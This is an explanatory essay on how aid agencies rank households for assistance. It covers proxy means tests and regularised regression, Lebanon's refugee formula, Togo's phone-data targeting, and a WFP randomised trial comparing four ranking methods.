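The score usually comes from a proxy means test (PMT) or a similar formula, which predicts spending per person from a household's traits. The agency must be able to find out these traits for every household on the register. Before using the formula, analysts should test it on households they did not use to fit it.

A short formula with invented weights shows what the score responds to:

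ln(*spending*) = 4.8 − 0.12 × *members* + 0.25 × *schooling* + 0.30 × *man*

Here *spending* is dollars per person per month. *Schooling* is 1 if the head of the household finished secondary school and 0 if not, and *man* is 1 if a man of working age lives there and 0 if not. Because of the logarithm, each weight is roughly a percentage change in predicted spending, so each extra member lowers it by about 11%.

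Suppose a family of five includes a working-age man, and the head of the family left school early. The formula gives 4.8 − 0.60 + 0.30 = 4.50, or $90 per person, so the family does not qualify if the line is $87. A new baby would lower the prediction to $80, and the family would qualify. If the man became too ill to work, the prediction would stay the same, because the formula uses his age and sex but not his wages.

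A formula can also fit its own sample too closely. Suppose only four families in the survey come from one Syrian province, and all four happened to have a good month. Ordinary regression minimizes the squared errors in the sample, so it would give that province a large positive weight. Every other family from there would then look richer than it is. With dozens of candidate predictors, many such coincidences are likely.

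Regularised regression reduces this problem by limiting how large the weights can be. One common version, the lasso, looks for the weights *p* that minimise

Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *p*₀ − Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ)², subject to Σⱼ |*p*ⱼ| ≤ λ

where *y*ᵢ is the logarithm of household *i*'s spending and *x*ᵢⱼ is its value for predictor *j*. The number λ acts as a budget. Giving weight to one predictor leaves less for the others, so predictors that barely help end up with a weight of exactly zero. Another version, ridge regression, limits the squares of the weights, which shrinks them without removing any.

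Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation. They split the sample into ten parts, fit the formula on nine and measure its errors on the tenth. They repeat this until each part has been the test once, then compare the average error for different values of λ.

### Lebanon's formula for Syrian refugees

UNHCR and WFP have used regression to select Syrian refugees in Lebanon for cash and food aid since 2016. *Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data* (Altındağ, O'Connell and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2018 version, which directed more than $380 million a year. The agencies relied on what refugees had already told UNHCR, such as their ages, education, former occupations, home province and disabilities. An ordinary proxy means test (PMT) would have required interviewers to visit every household and record its assets.

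The researchers took spending data from a survey of 4,364 households in April and May 2018 and matched each household to its UNHCR record. The survey's education data was more complete than UNHCR's, but the researchers trained the formula on UNHCR's because that was all the agencies had for most families. A formula trained on better data than it will later receive can look more accurate in testing than it is in use.

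About a third of the refugee households were already receiving aid. Aid raises a family's spending, which can make the family look as if it no longer needs help. The researchers therefore included current aid as a predictor in the formula, but set its weight to zero when they scored families for the next round. This precaution was sensible but imperfect. Because aid had gone to poor families, a regression can't cleanly separate what the aid added to their spending from how little they would have spent without it.

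The main test compared each household's predicted spending with its actual spending, using a line of $87 per person per month.

| Method | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression on UNHCR records | 25.9% | 36.4% |
| Lasso on UNHCR records | 26.7% | 30.9% |
| Random forest on UNHCR records | 23.1% | 39.1% |
| Lasso on a survey of traits and assets | 24.3% | 28.6% |

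The lasso selected about 55% of refugees. Choosing the same number at random would have missed about 45% of the poor, compared with 27% for the lasso. Judging by the two methods' error rates, the random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, selected about 26% more households than were poor, while the lasso selected about 6% more. The random forest seems to miss the fewest poor households, but an agency with a fixed budget could not have paid everyone it selected.

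The household survey reduced both errors by a little over two percentage points. Altındağ and colleagues call this difference statistically insignificant because the confidence intervals overlap, but they overlap only slightly, so the survey's advantage is probably real. It still may not have been worth the cost. At $25 a visit, surveying 200,000 households would cost about $5 million, enough to support 2,300 more families for a year. The survey would have kept roughly the same number of poor families from being wrongly excluded. One extra question about the type of housing, which mostly separates tents from apartments, would have eliminated the difference between the two methods.

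The agencies then checked the formula on 521 households that the original survey had not covered. Interviewers visited them in July 2018, and the formula's error rates were 29% to 30%, slightly lower than the cross-validation estimates for the same districts. The visits partly reassured field staff, who had doubted that anyone could judge a family without meeting it.

The formula missed many of the poorest families, which makes its average error of about 30% harder to tolerate than if it had misclassified only families near the cut-off. In a programme that reaches half the refugees, a perfect ranking would give the poorest tenth 20% of the aid. The formula gave them 15.3%, which implies that it missed nearly a quarter of them. Drawing lots among families near the cut-off would not help those the formula placed far above it.

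The formula also favoured some kinds of family over others. Households ranked near the poor end averaged 5.5 members, compared with 2.2 near the richer end. Women headed 46% of households near the poor end and 16% near the richer end. Working-age men made up a tenth of the members at the poor end and nearly half at the richer end. A destitute man living alone would therefore have found it hard to qualify.

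These error rates apply to a programme that covers more than half the population. The errors grew in simulations of smaller programmes, because identifying the poorest tenth is harder than identifying the poorer half. A formula that performs acceptably in a well-funded year can therefore do much worse after a budget cut, even if the families and the formula stay the same.

### Togo's Novissi programme

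Lebanon's agencies had a detailed register, but Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, had nothing similar when Covid-19 arrived in March 2020. Its last census, from 2011, did not record wealth. In April the government launched Novissi, which means "solidarity" in Ewé, to send cash to people who had lost work because of the lockdown. Applicants dialled in from any mobile phone and received the money through it.

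At first, the government paid people registered to vote in greater Lomé, the capital region, whose voter record listed an informal occupation, such as hairdresser or taxi driver. Women received about $22.50 a month and men $20. About 510,000 people received payments in this phase.

The government then worked with GiveDirectly and a team of researchers to reach poor people in rural areas. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, *Nature*, 2022) describes the result. The first phase had been for people whom the lockdown had hurt, but the government now asked the researchers to find the poorest people in the poorest places, whether or not the pandemic had made them poorer.

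The government first chose the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units, using a map of estimated wealth. A machine-learning model trained on household surveys from neighbouring countries had estimated the wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square in Togo from satellite images. The researchers averaged the squares in each canton, giving populated squares more weight. The map was only moderately accurate. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.57 with average consumption in a household survey, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

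Within those cantons, the team ranked people by their phone use. In September 2020 interviewers telephoned people who seemed to live there and asked about their households and possessions, completing 8,915 usable interviews. The researchers matched each person's answers to phone-company records from March to September. The records showed when people called or texted, for how long, through which tower, and how they used mobile data and mobile money, but not what anyone said.

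From these records the researchers calculated around a thousand features for each subscriber, such as the share of calls made at night. They then used gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The model estimated the daily consumption of every subscriber on the network. People who registered in the 100 cantons qualified if their estimate was below $1.25 a day. There was enough money for about 29% of registrants in those cantons.

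Although the model used a thousand features, most of its accuracy came from knowing roughly where people lived and travelled. The share of calls a person made in particular prefectures, the districts above cantons, was among its most useful features. With location features alone, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the survey's poverty measure, compared with 0.41 with all the features.

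The researchers replaced phone numbers with codes, and neither the government nor GiveDirectly saw the call records or the scores. The government received only a list of the SIM cards that qualified. This protected people's privacy, but it also prevented officials handling complaints from looking up how close a caller had come to qualifying.

### What the tests of Novissi measured

Aiken and colleagues tested the phone-based ranking for the rural programme by using the 2020 phone survey to see how many of the poorest 29% each method would miss. They also simulated a nationwide programme using 4,171 households from an in-person survey conducted in 2018 and 2019. Because each method selected exactly 29% of people, exclusion error and inclusion error are equal.

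| Method | Error in the 2020 rural test | Error in the nationwide simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers (Novissi's first rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest occupation (farm workers) | 59% | 48% |
| Phone records with machine learning | **53%** | **50%** |
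| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | – | 40% |
| PMT | – | **37%** |

In the rural test, the phone model missed 53% of the poorest people. The other methods available to the government missed between 59% and 78%, with the best geographic rule missing 61%. Reaching 8 more of every 100 of the poorest people than that rule is a useful gain in an emergency, but the phone model still missed more than half.

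Novissi's first rule did worse than a random draw at finding the poorest farmers. The government chose the rule in April to find townspeople who had lost work, so this result is unsurprising and doesn't mean the choice was a bad one.

The 53% from the rural test measures how well the phone model reproduced another model's estimate of poverty. Asking about consumption takes too long by phone, so the researchers estimated it for people in the 2020 survey with a PMT based on 12 household traits and used that estimate as the benchmark. This PMT explained about 48% of the variation in consumption in the earlier national survey.

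In the earlier survey, the researchers could compare phone-based predictions with both measures. Among rural households, the predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the PMT but only 0.31 with actual consumption. Nationally, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.46. So the phone model probably missed more than 53% of the people who consumed least.

The phone model's advantage over the other methods is more trustworthy. When the researchers repeated the nationwide simulation with the PMT as the benchmark, every method looked more accurate, and the phone model's lead over the others did not grow much. However, the PMT included a household's prefecture. This helped the rule that chose the poorest prefectures, and probably also the phone model, which relied heavily on location.

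In the nationwide simulation, which used actual consumption, the phone model's advantage almost disappeared. It missed 50% of the poorest, only slightly fewer than the canton rule and slightly more than a rule that paid farm workers. The researchers concluded that phone data help most when people live in similar places and do similar work, so that simpler rules don't distinguish between them.

A proxy means test (PMT) would have missed 37%, but Togo had no register with the information to calculate one. That figure is close to a best case because the researchers built and tested the PMT on the same survey, whereas a government would usually apply a formula that was already several years old. All the nationwide figures leave out households without an active phone number on record. Households that gave no number were poorer, consuming an average of $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56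 for those that gave one.

The team also estimated the effect on welfare, using the formula introduced earlier with ρ set to 3, which gives the poor much more weight. They assumed a budget of $4 million for 154,238 registrants. Sharing it equally would have given each person about $26, while paying only 29% of them would have given each recipient about $89. In the rural programme, the phone model produced more welfare than the geographic rules or the asset index. Nationwide, these methods did about equally well. All of them beat equal payments to everybody if the government chose the right number of recipients.

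To test fairness, the researchers compared each household's predicted rank with its true rank and checked whether any group tended to rank too high or too low. They looked at gender, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children. The phone model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, and the differences between other groups were small. The geographic rules produced the largest imbalances, perhaps because ethnic groups tend to live in particular regions.

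This is reassuring about the model but not about the whole programme. The fairness test covered only heads of household with active phones. In rural Togo, 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men, and the test excluded women without one. The programme could therefore reach mostly men even if the model treated everyone it scored alike.

### People who never reached the algorithm

To receive rural Novissi payments, a poor person had to get past six hurdles, and Aiken and colleagues estimated how many people cleared each:

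- having a voter card: 83–98%
- having access to a phone and SIM card: 50–85%
- having used that SIM recently enough for the model to produce a score: 72–97%
- hearing about the programme and trying to register: 35–46%
- completing the registration, which took four attempts on average: 72%
- being recognised as poor by the model: 47%.

Multiplying the lowest figures (0.83 × 0.50 × 0.72 × 0.35 × 0.72 × 0.47) gives about 3.5%, and multiplying the highest gives about 12.6%. By this calculation, the programme paid between one in 28 and one in eight of the poorest people in the places it served.

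The calculation is too pessimistic because it treats the hurdles as independent. Suppose 20% of people have no voter card and 20% have no phone. If these are different people, 40% are shut out, but if they are the same people, only 20% are. The researchers used the 2020 phone survey to follow the same respondents from one hurdle to the next. The table shows what happened to the poorest 29%.

| Hurdle | Estimated separately | Poorest phone users who cleared it, among those who got that far | Left out of 100 |
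|---|---|---|---|
| Voter card | 83–98% | 99.8% | 99.8 |
| Trying to register | 35–46% | 61% | 60.4 |
| Completing registration | 72% | 79% | 47.5 |
| Recognised as poor by the model | 47% | 61% | 28.8 |

Multiplying the separate estimates for these four hurdles would leave between 10 and 15 people out of 100, but following real respondents through all four leaves 29. The second figure is higher partly because nearly everyone with a phone had a voter card, so that hurdle stopped almost nobody. Poor people were also more likely than others to try to register, and the model was better at recognising the poor among people who had registered than among phone users in general.

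The survey could not measure the two phone hurdles, because everyone in it had a working phone. If phone access and recent use were independent of the other hurdles, including them would reduce the 29 to between 10 and 24. This range is rough because people could register their own SIM card on a neighbour's phone, so lacking a phone of their own did not always exclude them.

Of the 71 poor phone users who missed out, about 39 never tried to register, 13 tried and failed, and 19 registered but had an estimate that was too high. The algorithm accounted for roughly a quarter of these exclusions. A ministry could have reached more poor people through radio announcements and a simpler registration menu than through a better model. It would also have needed more money, because the budget covered only 29% of registrants and additional poor registrants would have competed for the same grants.

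The model could score only people who had recently used their phones, which made recent phone use a condition for aid. About 27% of the SIM cards that people registered had not been used to make a call or send a text between March and September. Some people had probably bought a SIM card to apply, and some families may have used a spare one for a second member. These applicants could have been as poor as anyone who qualified.

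### Scores that go out of date

A score becomes less accurate as people's circumstances and phone habits change. In Togo the timing was close to ideal because the researchers finished their survey just before the payments began. They then tested what would have happened with data that were 18 months to two years old.

With current data, 51% of the people the phone model selected were among the poorest 29%. That share fell to 46% with an old model and current phone records, and to 44% when both were old. Choosing the poorest prefectures gave 43% on the same sample, so less than two years of ageing removed most of the phone model's advantage over that method. In addition, 21% of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been active in 2019 and would have had no score.

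Age may not explain the whole decline. The older survey covered the entire country in person, while the newer one covered poor rural cantons by phone, and the pandemic had changed people's lives in between. But an agency that reuses an old model in a new emergency is likely to face similar differences.

Lebanon's formula relied on traits that change more slowly, such as education and household structure. Altındağ and colleagues suggested that annual updates might add little in a stable situation, but the agencies updated their scores every year anyway. The survey took place in April and May, and the resulting scores determined aid from November until the following October, so the spending data were about 17 months old by the last payment.

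Even traits that change slowly can become poor predictors of need when the economy changes. A million Lebanese pounds was worth about $670 in 2018 but only about $66 by the time of the 2021–22 experiment. A family's size and schooling might have stayed the same over that period while its ability to buy food changed greatly.

Even with fresh phone records, a model can fail to detect changes in people's lives. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, by Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, reports on a randomised trial of Novissi. Recipients surveyed at the end of the trial had better food security and mental health than people who received no money, and felt better off. Welfare estimates based on phone records did not show similar benefits. This gives reason to doubt an earlier suggestion by Aiken and colleagues that phone data might one day identify the people whose consumption had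 fallen most after a disaster.

A likely explanation is that the phone model had mostly learned lasting differences between people, such as which region they lived in. A few months of cash can improve a family's meals without changing where it makes its calls. An agency could therefore use such a model to decide whom to enrol, but could not reliably tell from the same data whether the aid had worked or whether a family had recently started going hungry.

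### When people learn the rule

A score can also become less accurate because people respond to it. In Indonesia, researchers added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census, and people then reported 16% fewer in a later survey. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula for a welfare programme, which led to manipulation equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites both cases as evidence that a formula fitted before people know about it may not work once they do.

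Gaming harms a ranking only when families do it unequally. Suppose an agency has one grant and gives it to the family with the lower predicted spending. The Diallos score 40 and the better-off Mensahs score 46. Each weekly phone call adds 2 points, so the Mensahs make four fewer calls a week, reduce their score to 38 and get the grant. If the Diallos also made four fewer calls, they would score 32 and still get the grant. But some families don't know the rule, and others can't easily cut their calls because they need their phones to find work.

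Agencies commonly defend a formula by keeping it secret and refitting it from time to time. Björkegren and colleagues proposed allowing for manipulation when choosing the weights. In the simplest version, a person whose usual behaviour is *x* changes it to *x* + β/*c* once the formula gives that behaviour a weight of β, where *c* measures how costly it is for that person to change. Ordinary regression fits β to people's usual behaviour. The new method looks for the weights that minimise

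Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ − β₀ − β(*x*ᵢ + β/*c*ᵢ)]²

so that the formula fits the behaviour people will show after they learn the rule. It tends to put less weight on behaviour that is cheap to fake. If phone calls added only half a point each, the Mensahs' four missing calls would lower their score by just 2 points, and they would have less reason to bother.

The robust method is less accurate than ordinary regression when nobody manipulates the formula, so an agency that expects no manipulation would do better with ordinary regression. In one of the researchers' computer simulations, ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.27 without manipulation and almost 4,000 with it. The robust method's error was 9.2 without manipulation and 1.9 with it.

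To test the method on real people, the researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, Kenya, and gave them an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks participants had no task, and in others the app offered them money to change a randomly chosen behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text they sent. This showed which behaviours were easiest to fake. People could change their outgoing messages more easily than their incoming ones, and texts more easily than calls. They found it harder to change complicated measures, such as how much their call lengths varied.

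The app then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if a model classified them a certain way based on their phone use, for example as high earners. Some participants also saw details of how the model made its decision. Telling people the rule reduced the performance of standard models by 23% on average, but reduced that of the robust models by only about 8%.

The experiment imitated apps that offer loans, and participants earned money by looking rich rather than poor. Phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in their incomes, so the income model had little accuracy to lose. People could try harder to game an aid formula with higher stakes, including by buying advice from brokers. Still, the comparison between the two kinds of model suggests that a government could publish its rule without making it worthless.

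Novissi's rural phase was harder to game than a permanent programme would be. The model used phone records from March to September 2020, and registration began in November, so it was too late for people to influence their scores by making fewer calls. If the government repeated the exercise every year, people would have time to adapt. They might move their calls to a second SIM card or stop using mobile money, which would make the score less accurate and their lives harder.

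A complicated model is somewhat harder to game, since few people could work out how a thousand features affect their score. But the complexity also keeps honest applicants from understanding why they were refused. With Lebanon's formula, an agency could in principle tell a family that its record omitted a child, and the family could correct it. A Togolese farmer whom the phone model rejected had no comparable fact to check, and would have had to find another way to prove that he was poor.

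## Testing whether the ranking finds the right people

An agency that ranks households with a formula seldom knows how many it has ranked wrongly. To find out, it can survey some households and compare their need with the aid they received. It can apply several methods to the same data and compare the resulting lists. It can also run a randomised trial, assigning each household a method by chance and then seeing how people fare. WFP ran such a trial in Lebanon in 2024, when it stopped feeding more than 30,000 households.

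### Surveys and simulations

The error rates for Lebanon's refugee formula and Togo's phone model came from comparing predictions with survey data. That comparison shows how well a ranking reproduces the benchmark measure, but not whether aid reached the people at the top of the list. A survey can also check this if interviewers ask who received aid.

*Does Social Assistance Reach the Most Vulnerable in Settings with Forced Displacement?* (Lain and Hoogeveen, 2026) uses a survey of this kind from the Central African Republic, which covered people inside and outside camps for the displaced. People who consumed less were no more likely to receive assistance than people who consumed more. Assistance depended instead on living in a camp. A displaced household in the richest fifth inside a camp was more than twice as likely to receive aid as a household in the poorest fifth outside. Agencies were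 in effect using the camp as their criterion, so this was not the result of a malfunctioning formula.

Aid may have lifted some camp households into the richest fifth, which would exaggerate the contrast. But displaced people outside the camps also received less than those inside, regardless of how much they consumed. People who had lived in a camp for longer were more likely to get help, which gives families a reason to stay. In simulations, targeting by consumption reduced the depth and severity of poverty. The reduction would be smaller if an agency had to predict consumption with a PMT than if it knew consumption exactly.

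Simulations are cheap, and nobody loses food because of them, but which method comes out ahead can depend on the benchmark. *How to Target Households in Adaptive Social Protection Systems?* compared methods using panel data from Niger, which follow the same households over time. A proxy means test (PMT) was better at finding households that stayed poor, while household economy analysis, which sorts families by how they make a living and what they own, was better at finding those that were temporarily short of food. An agency that tested both methods against only one kind of hardship would have wrongly concluded that one was better overall.

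A simulation can also include the cost of each method. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) compared a PMT, a phone-based model and community knowledge, using data from Bangladesh and Togo. For Bangladesh, they had records from all the major phone companies and detailed consumption surveys of 5,000 households. An earlier draft, *Poverty Targeting at Scale* (2025), also describes wealth rankings by residents of 180 neighbourhoods and a census of 100,000 households. The programme would give $300 each to the 22,000 poorest.

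The proxy means test (PMT) was the most accurate method, but phone data gave better value when the budget was small relative to the number of households screened. Suppose a PMT interview costs $4. Interviewing 100,000 households costs $400,000, which is 6% of the $6.6 million needed for 22,000 grants. If the agency can afford only 2,200 grants, the same interviews cost 61% as much as the grants themselves. A cheaper method can then do more good despite making more mistakes. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues estimated that phone-based targeting would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

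*Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods* (Premand and Schnitzer, 2018) examined how people react to different selection methods and whether the households one method selects benefit more than those another would have selected, which surveys and simulations cannot show. The study randomly assigned 318 villages in Niger's national cash programme to community selection, a proxy means test (PMT) or a formula for finding households that were temporarily short of food. The published version (2021) reports that manipulation and poor information affected community selection, which may explain why it was not the method people considered most legitimate. On some measures of welfare, the programme did more for households selected by the PMT than for those selected by communities.

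### Four rankings for 58,501 families

WFP began giving food parcels to Lebanese households in July 2020, as the country's economy collapsed, in a programme separate from its aid to Syrian refugees. A household received one parcel a month for every two members, up to three parcels. Each was worth about $32, and together they supplied at least 1,300 kilocalories per person per day. By 2023 the programme reached more than 5% of Lebanon's population.

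The country office then had to make cuts, and it did not know which ranking to trust. *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis* (Baliki, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment the office ran in response. A computer randomly split 58,501 households into four equal groups. A different method ranked the households in each group, and the 43% it rated most vulnerable kept their food aid for 2024. In total, 25,160 households stayed on the list and 33,341 came off it.

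Three of the methods were PMTs. One predicted spending per person, one the Food Consumption Score and one CARI. Analysts trained them on a national survey of 3,597 households, after removing the richest quarter, and applied them to a census of the families receiving parcels. The spending model was by far the strongest, explaining 56% of the variation in households outside its training data. The diet models that the researchers tried explained between 13% and 27%. A model that predicts diets this poorly will often miss the families who eat worst, even though diet seems the right thing to predict for a food programme.

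The fourth method was a categorical score. The researchers asked 28 aid workers and other specialists to rank the ten criteria they considered most important, then converted the answers into points. A household with no income gained 27 points, and one with a car lost 27.

Some of the criteria overlap, so one misfortune can count several times. Under the published weights, a physical disability in the head of the household adds 47.4 points because it meets four criteria. A disabled widow of 70 who lives alone scores 122.6 before anyone considers her possessions or income. A couple scores 23 if they have six children, one aged four, rent a two-room house and live on the father's occasional labour. The experts may have wanted the widow to come first, but they ranked the criteria one at a time and did not choose the size of that gap.

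The score therefore selected different kinds of households than the PMTs did. Women headed 53% of the households it selected, compared with 25% to 32% of those the PMTs selected. Its households had about 1.5 fewer members than those the spending PMT selected, and their heads were about ten years older.

The next table shows, for each pair of methods, the share of households selected by one that the other also selected, calculated from the trial's allocation data. Two methods that picked households at random would agree on 43%.

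| | Diet PMT | CARI PMT | Categorical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending PMT | 66% | 80% | 44% |
| Diet PMT | – | 76% | 53% |
| CARI PMT | – | – | 50% |

The spending PMT and the categorical score, both common ways of finding vulnerable families, agreed hardly more often than chance would produce.

### Comparing families who could have gone either way

The trial compares families that the four methods rated in the same way. A simple comparison of families who kept their food with families who lost it would mislead, because WFP chose to keep giving food to those it thought were worse off.

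The researchers worked out what each of the four methods would have decided about every household, including the three methods not applied to it. Four yes-or-no decisions give 16 possible combinations, which they call eligibility spaces. One space contains the 2,825 households that the spending and CARI PMTs would have kept and the other two methods would have dropped. Random assignment put 1,414 of them in an arm that kept them and 1,411 in an arm that dropped them, so the two groups should differ only in whether they kept receiving food.

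The same logic works in every space where the methods disagreed. The researchers combined these comparisons in one equation:

*Y*ᵢ = α*D*ᵢ + γₛ + controls + error

Here *Y*ᵢ is an outcome for household *i*, such as its diet score, and *D*ᵢ is 1 if the household lost its food and 0 otherwise. The term γₛ is a separate baseline for each eligibility space *s*, so the equation compares households only with others in their own space. The number α is the average effect of losing food.

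The four methods disagreed about 61% of households. All four would have kept another 13% and dropped the remaining 26%, so the trial could not compare kept and dropped households within either group. This is a serious gap because the 15,295 households that every method would have dropped made up 46% of those that lost their food aid, and the trial has no direct estimate of how the loss affected them.

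### What losing the food did

Interviewers visited about 6,400 households in May and June 2024 and returned in January and February 2025. These are the average effects of losing food in the spaces where the methods disagreed:

| Outcome | After about 5 months | After about 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Food Consumption Score | down 3%, from 55.5 to 54 | no clear difference |
| Reduced Coping Strategies Index (higher is worse) | up 0.70 points (4%) | up 1.26 points (9%) |
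| Monthly spending on food | up $13.42 | up $11.00 |
| Life satisfaction | down 0.11 standard deviations | down 0.18 |
| Trust in UN agencies and charities | down 0.25 standard deviations | down 0.13 |

Families replaced part of the food by buying more, mainly on credit, but the extra spending covered only about 40% of a parcel's market value. They ate pulses less often and, in the first months, spent less on fruit and protein. In the first survey, families who had lost food were four percentage points more likely to have sold household goods. By the second, they were two points more likely to have sold things they needed to earn a living, such as tools or livestock.

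These effects are modest, partly because the parcels were small, worth about 13% of the median Lebanese household's total spending. Losing a ration that supplied most of a family's food would presumably do far more damage.

The second survey also followed a war. In September 2024 Israel's conflict with Lebanon escalated into a ground invasion and heavy bombing, and more than a quarter of the population left their homes. From October, WFP gave emergency cash to households in the affected areas not already getting its food. By the second survey, 74% of the households that had lost their parcels had received three months of this cash. A family of six could get $145, compared with parcels worth $95.

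Baliki and colleagues therefore treat the 12-month results as a lower bound on the harm. That is reasonable for outcomes that cash can improve quickly, such as diet. The bound is less certain to hold in peacetime, because losing a regular food supply may hurt more during a war. Families who had recently received the larger payment were nevertheless less satisfied with their lives, and coping worse, than families who had kept their parcels.

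Losing aid harmed food security more in households that more of the methods would have kept on aid. Households that only one method would have kept raised their food spending by 0.2 standard deviations after losing aid. Those that three would have kept showed no clear increase in the first survey, probably because they had nothing more to spend. Diets and coping also tended to worsen more in households that more methods would have kept, though this pattern was weaker, and psychological well-being showed no consistent pattern. The effects differed little by wealth, disability or the sex of the household head, so the families who suffered most were hard to identify from any single trait.

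WFP also tested whether a warning would help. It continued food aid until June 2024 for 960 of the households due to lose it. By early 2025 they were in much the same position as families whose food had stopped a year earlier, so there was no sign that they had managed to prepare.

But this was not a clean test of six months' notice, because the text message sent in December told these families only that they would "continue to receive in-kind food assistance" from January to June, not that the food would then stop. They learned it would stop from a reminder in April, about two months before the last distribution. The survey firm also had the wrong list for the first round and reached only 31% of these families. A clear warning in December might have worked better, although a family already buying food on credit has little to set aside.

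### The same average with different losers

Baliki and colleagues also compared the four arms overall, counting both the families who kept their food and those who lost it. Average diets, food spending and psychological well-being barely differed between arms, and even the PMT trained on diets did not lead to better diets. A year after the cut, the categorical arm scored 16.0 on the coping index and the spending arm 14.9, but with so many outcomes, a few gaps of that size are to be expected by chance.

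The trial's design made large differences between methods unlikely, so its results don't show that the choice of method is unimportant. Every arm distributed food to the same number of households. Switching methods could raise the average only if the families who gained food benefited from it more than the families who lost it would have.

Take the spending PMT and the categorical score. About 24% of households would keep their food under the PMT and lose it under the score, and another 24% the reverse. Losing food reduced life satisfaction by 0.11 standard deviations on average. Suppose that the food was worth twice as much, 0.22, to the families only the PMT would keep, and nothing at all to those only the score would keep. The difference between the two arms would be

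0.24 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05 standard deviations

The trial's sample was large enough to detect differences of 0.1 or more, according to its public registration, *Re-targeting Humanitarian Assistance* (Baliki, Dunsch and Guariso, 2025). The trial would probably have missed an effect of 0.05, even though more than half of the households that the score kept (24 of every 43) would not have benefited from the food.

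The choice of method mattered much more to individual families than the averages suggest. Across the whole caseload, each of these two methods would have fed about 14,000 households that the other would have dropped. In the earlier experiment with Syrian refugees in Lebanon, different rules also favoured different families while average outcomes hardly changed. The trial in Niger found larger benefits for people selected by the proxy means test (PMT), but it compared recipients only with other recipients, so families who got nothing did not reduce the difference.

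An agency that has promised to put the worst-off first has to check whether its method found them. When methods produce the same average welfare, choosing the cheapest makes sense only for an agency that cares about the total and not about who goes hungry.

### Which method kept the worse-off

The Lebanese trial is less decisive on this question than its size suggests. The census recorded families' traits but not their spending or diets, so nobody can calculate exclusion error for the 58,501 households. The researchers had to judge the methods by indirect evidence.

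One way to check a method is to compare the families it dropped with the families it kept. If it kept the worse-off, the families it dropped should eat better, score lower on coping and worry less. The table shows the gaps between the two groups in the first survey, calculated from the trial's annexes.

| Method | Diet score | Coping index | Worry index | Household food spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
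| Spending PMT | +1.1 | −4.1 | −0.6 | +$4 |
| Diet PMT | +4.6 | −2.3 | +0.1 | +$18 |
| CARI PMT | +3.5 | −3.3 | −0.7 | +$9 |
| Categorical score | +2.2 | +0.7 | +1.7 | +$55 |

All three proxy means tests kept families who were struggling more to cope than the families they dropped. The categorical score did not, and the families it dropped worried more than the families it kept. Baliki and colleagues concluded that the categorical score was less precise than the proxy means tests.

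The other two columns do not support that verdict. The categorical score did about as well as the spending PMT on diet. It looks best by a wide margin on food spending, which the researchers also cite in the PMTs' favour, because the families it dropped spent $55 a month more on food than those it kept. Much of that gap probably reflects family size, since the figure is for the whole household and the score favours small households. All these gaps also include the effect of the aid itself, because the interviews took place after the cut.

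The categorical score also did worse on wealth. Of the households it dropped, 38% were in the poorer half of the caseload, compared with 30% of those the PMTs dropped. However, this test gives the PMTs an advantage, because it measures wealth with an index of household assets that the PMTs could also use as predictors. The case against the categorical score is therefore moderately strong on coping, worry and wealth, but it depends on which hardship one counts.

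The other studies found broadly similar results. PMTs tend to be the most accurate when the benchmark is lasting poverty, as in Bangladesh and in the simulations for Niger. Selection by group can miss very poor people outside the chosen groups, as in the Central African Republic. But the Lebanese score was not a good example of a simple method. It had 55 criteria, many of them overlapping, and a shorter list with less overlap might have done better. The trial also didn't test whether simple methods cost less, which is their main attraction, because all four arms used the same census.

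### What the appeals reveal

Families who lost their food aid could appeal by phone or online, and 52% did. The rate was 50% under the spending PMT, 52% under the diet PMT and 56% under the categorical score. Every family received the same message, which did not mention a method, so they could not have been objecting to one. The rates therefore do not measure how far people accepted each method, although Baliki and colleagues use them that way. They show only that the categorical score dropped more people who were likely to appeal.

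The people who appealed might be the ones who were wrongly dropped. The researchers found that 62% of families appealed when all three of the other methods would have kept them, compared with 50% when none would have. This is some evidence that appeals reflect need. However, nearly two-thirds of the families in the 62% group had lost their food under the categorical score, so that score's higher appeal rate and this group's higher rate are partly the same finding.

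Suppose WFP had treated an appeal as an alarm, and that the families whom three other methods would have kept were the real mistakes. There were about 2,970 of them among the households that lost food without the extra six months:

- mistaken exclusions that led to an appeal: 62% of 2,970 ≈ 1,840
- mistaken exclusions that did not: 38% of 2,970 ≈ 1,130
- all appeals: 52% of 32,361 ≈ 16,830
- share of appeals that concern a mistake: 1,840 / 16,830 ≈ 11%.

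These families made up 9% of everyone who lost food, so a reviewer who checked appeals at random would find a mistake only slightly more often than one who picked at random from all dropped households. More than a third of the mistakes would never reach the reviewer.

An appeal is a weak signal because nearly any family that loses free food has reason to ask for it back, and WFP's message told them how. Among families that all four methods rejected, 50% appealed. They may have just been hopeful, or the methods may have missed something about them, and the trial can't show which. A low appeal rate wouldn't be reassuring either, since people also stay silent when they can't read the message or don't expect an answer. The facts in appeals, such as a disability missing from the record, are more useful than the number of appeals.

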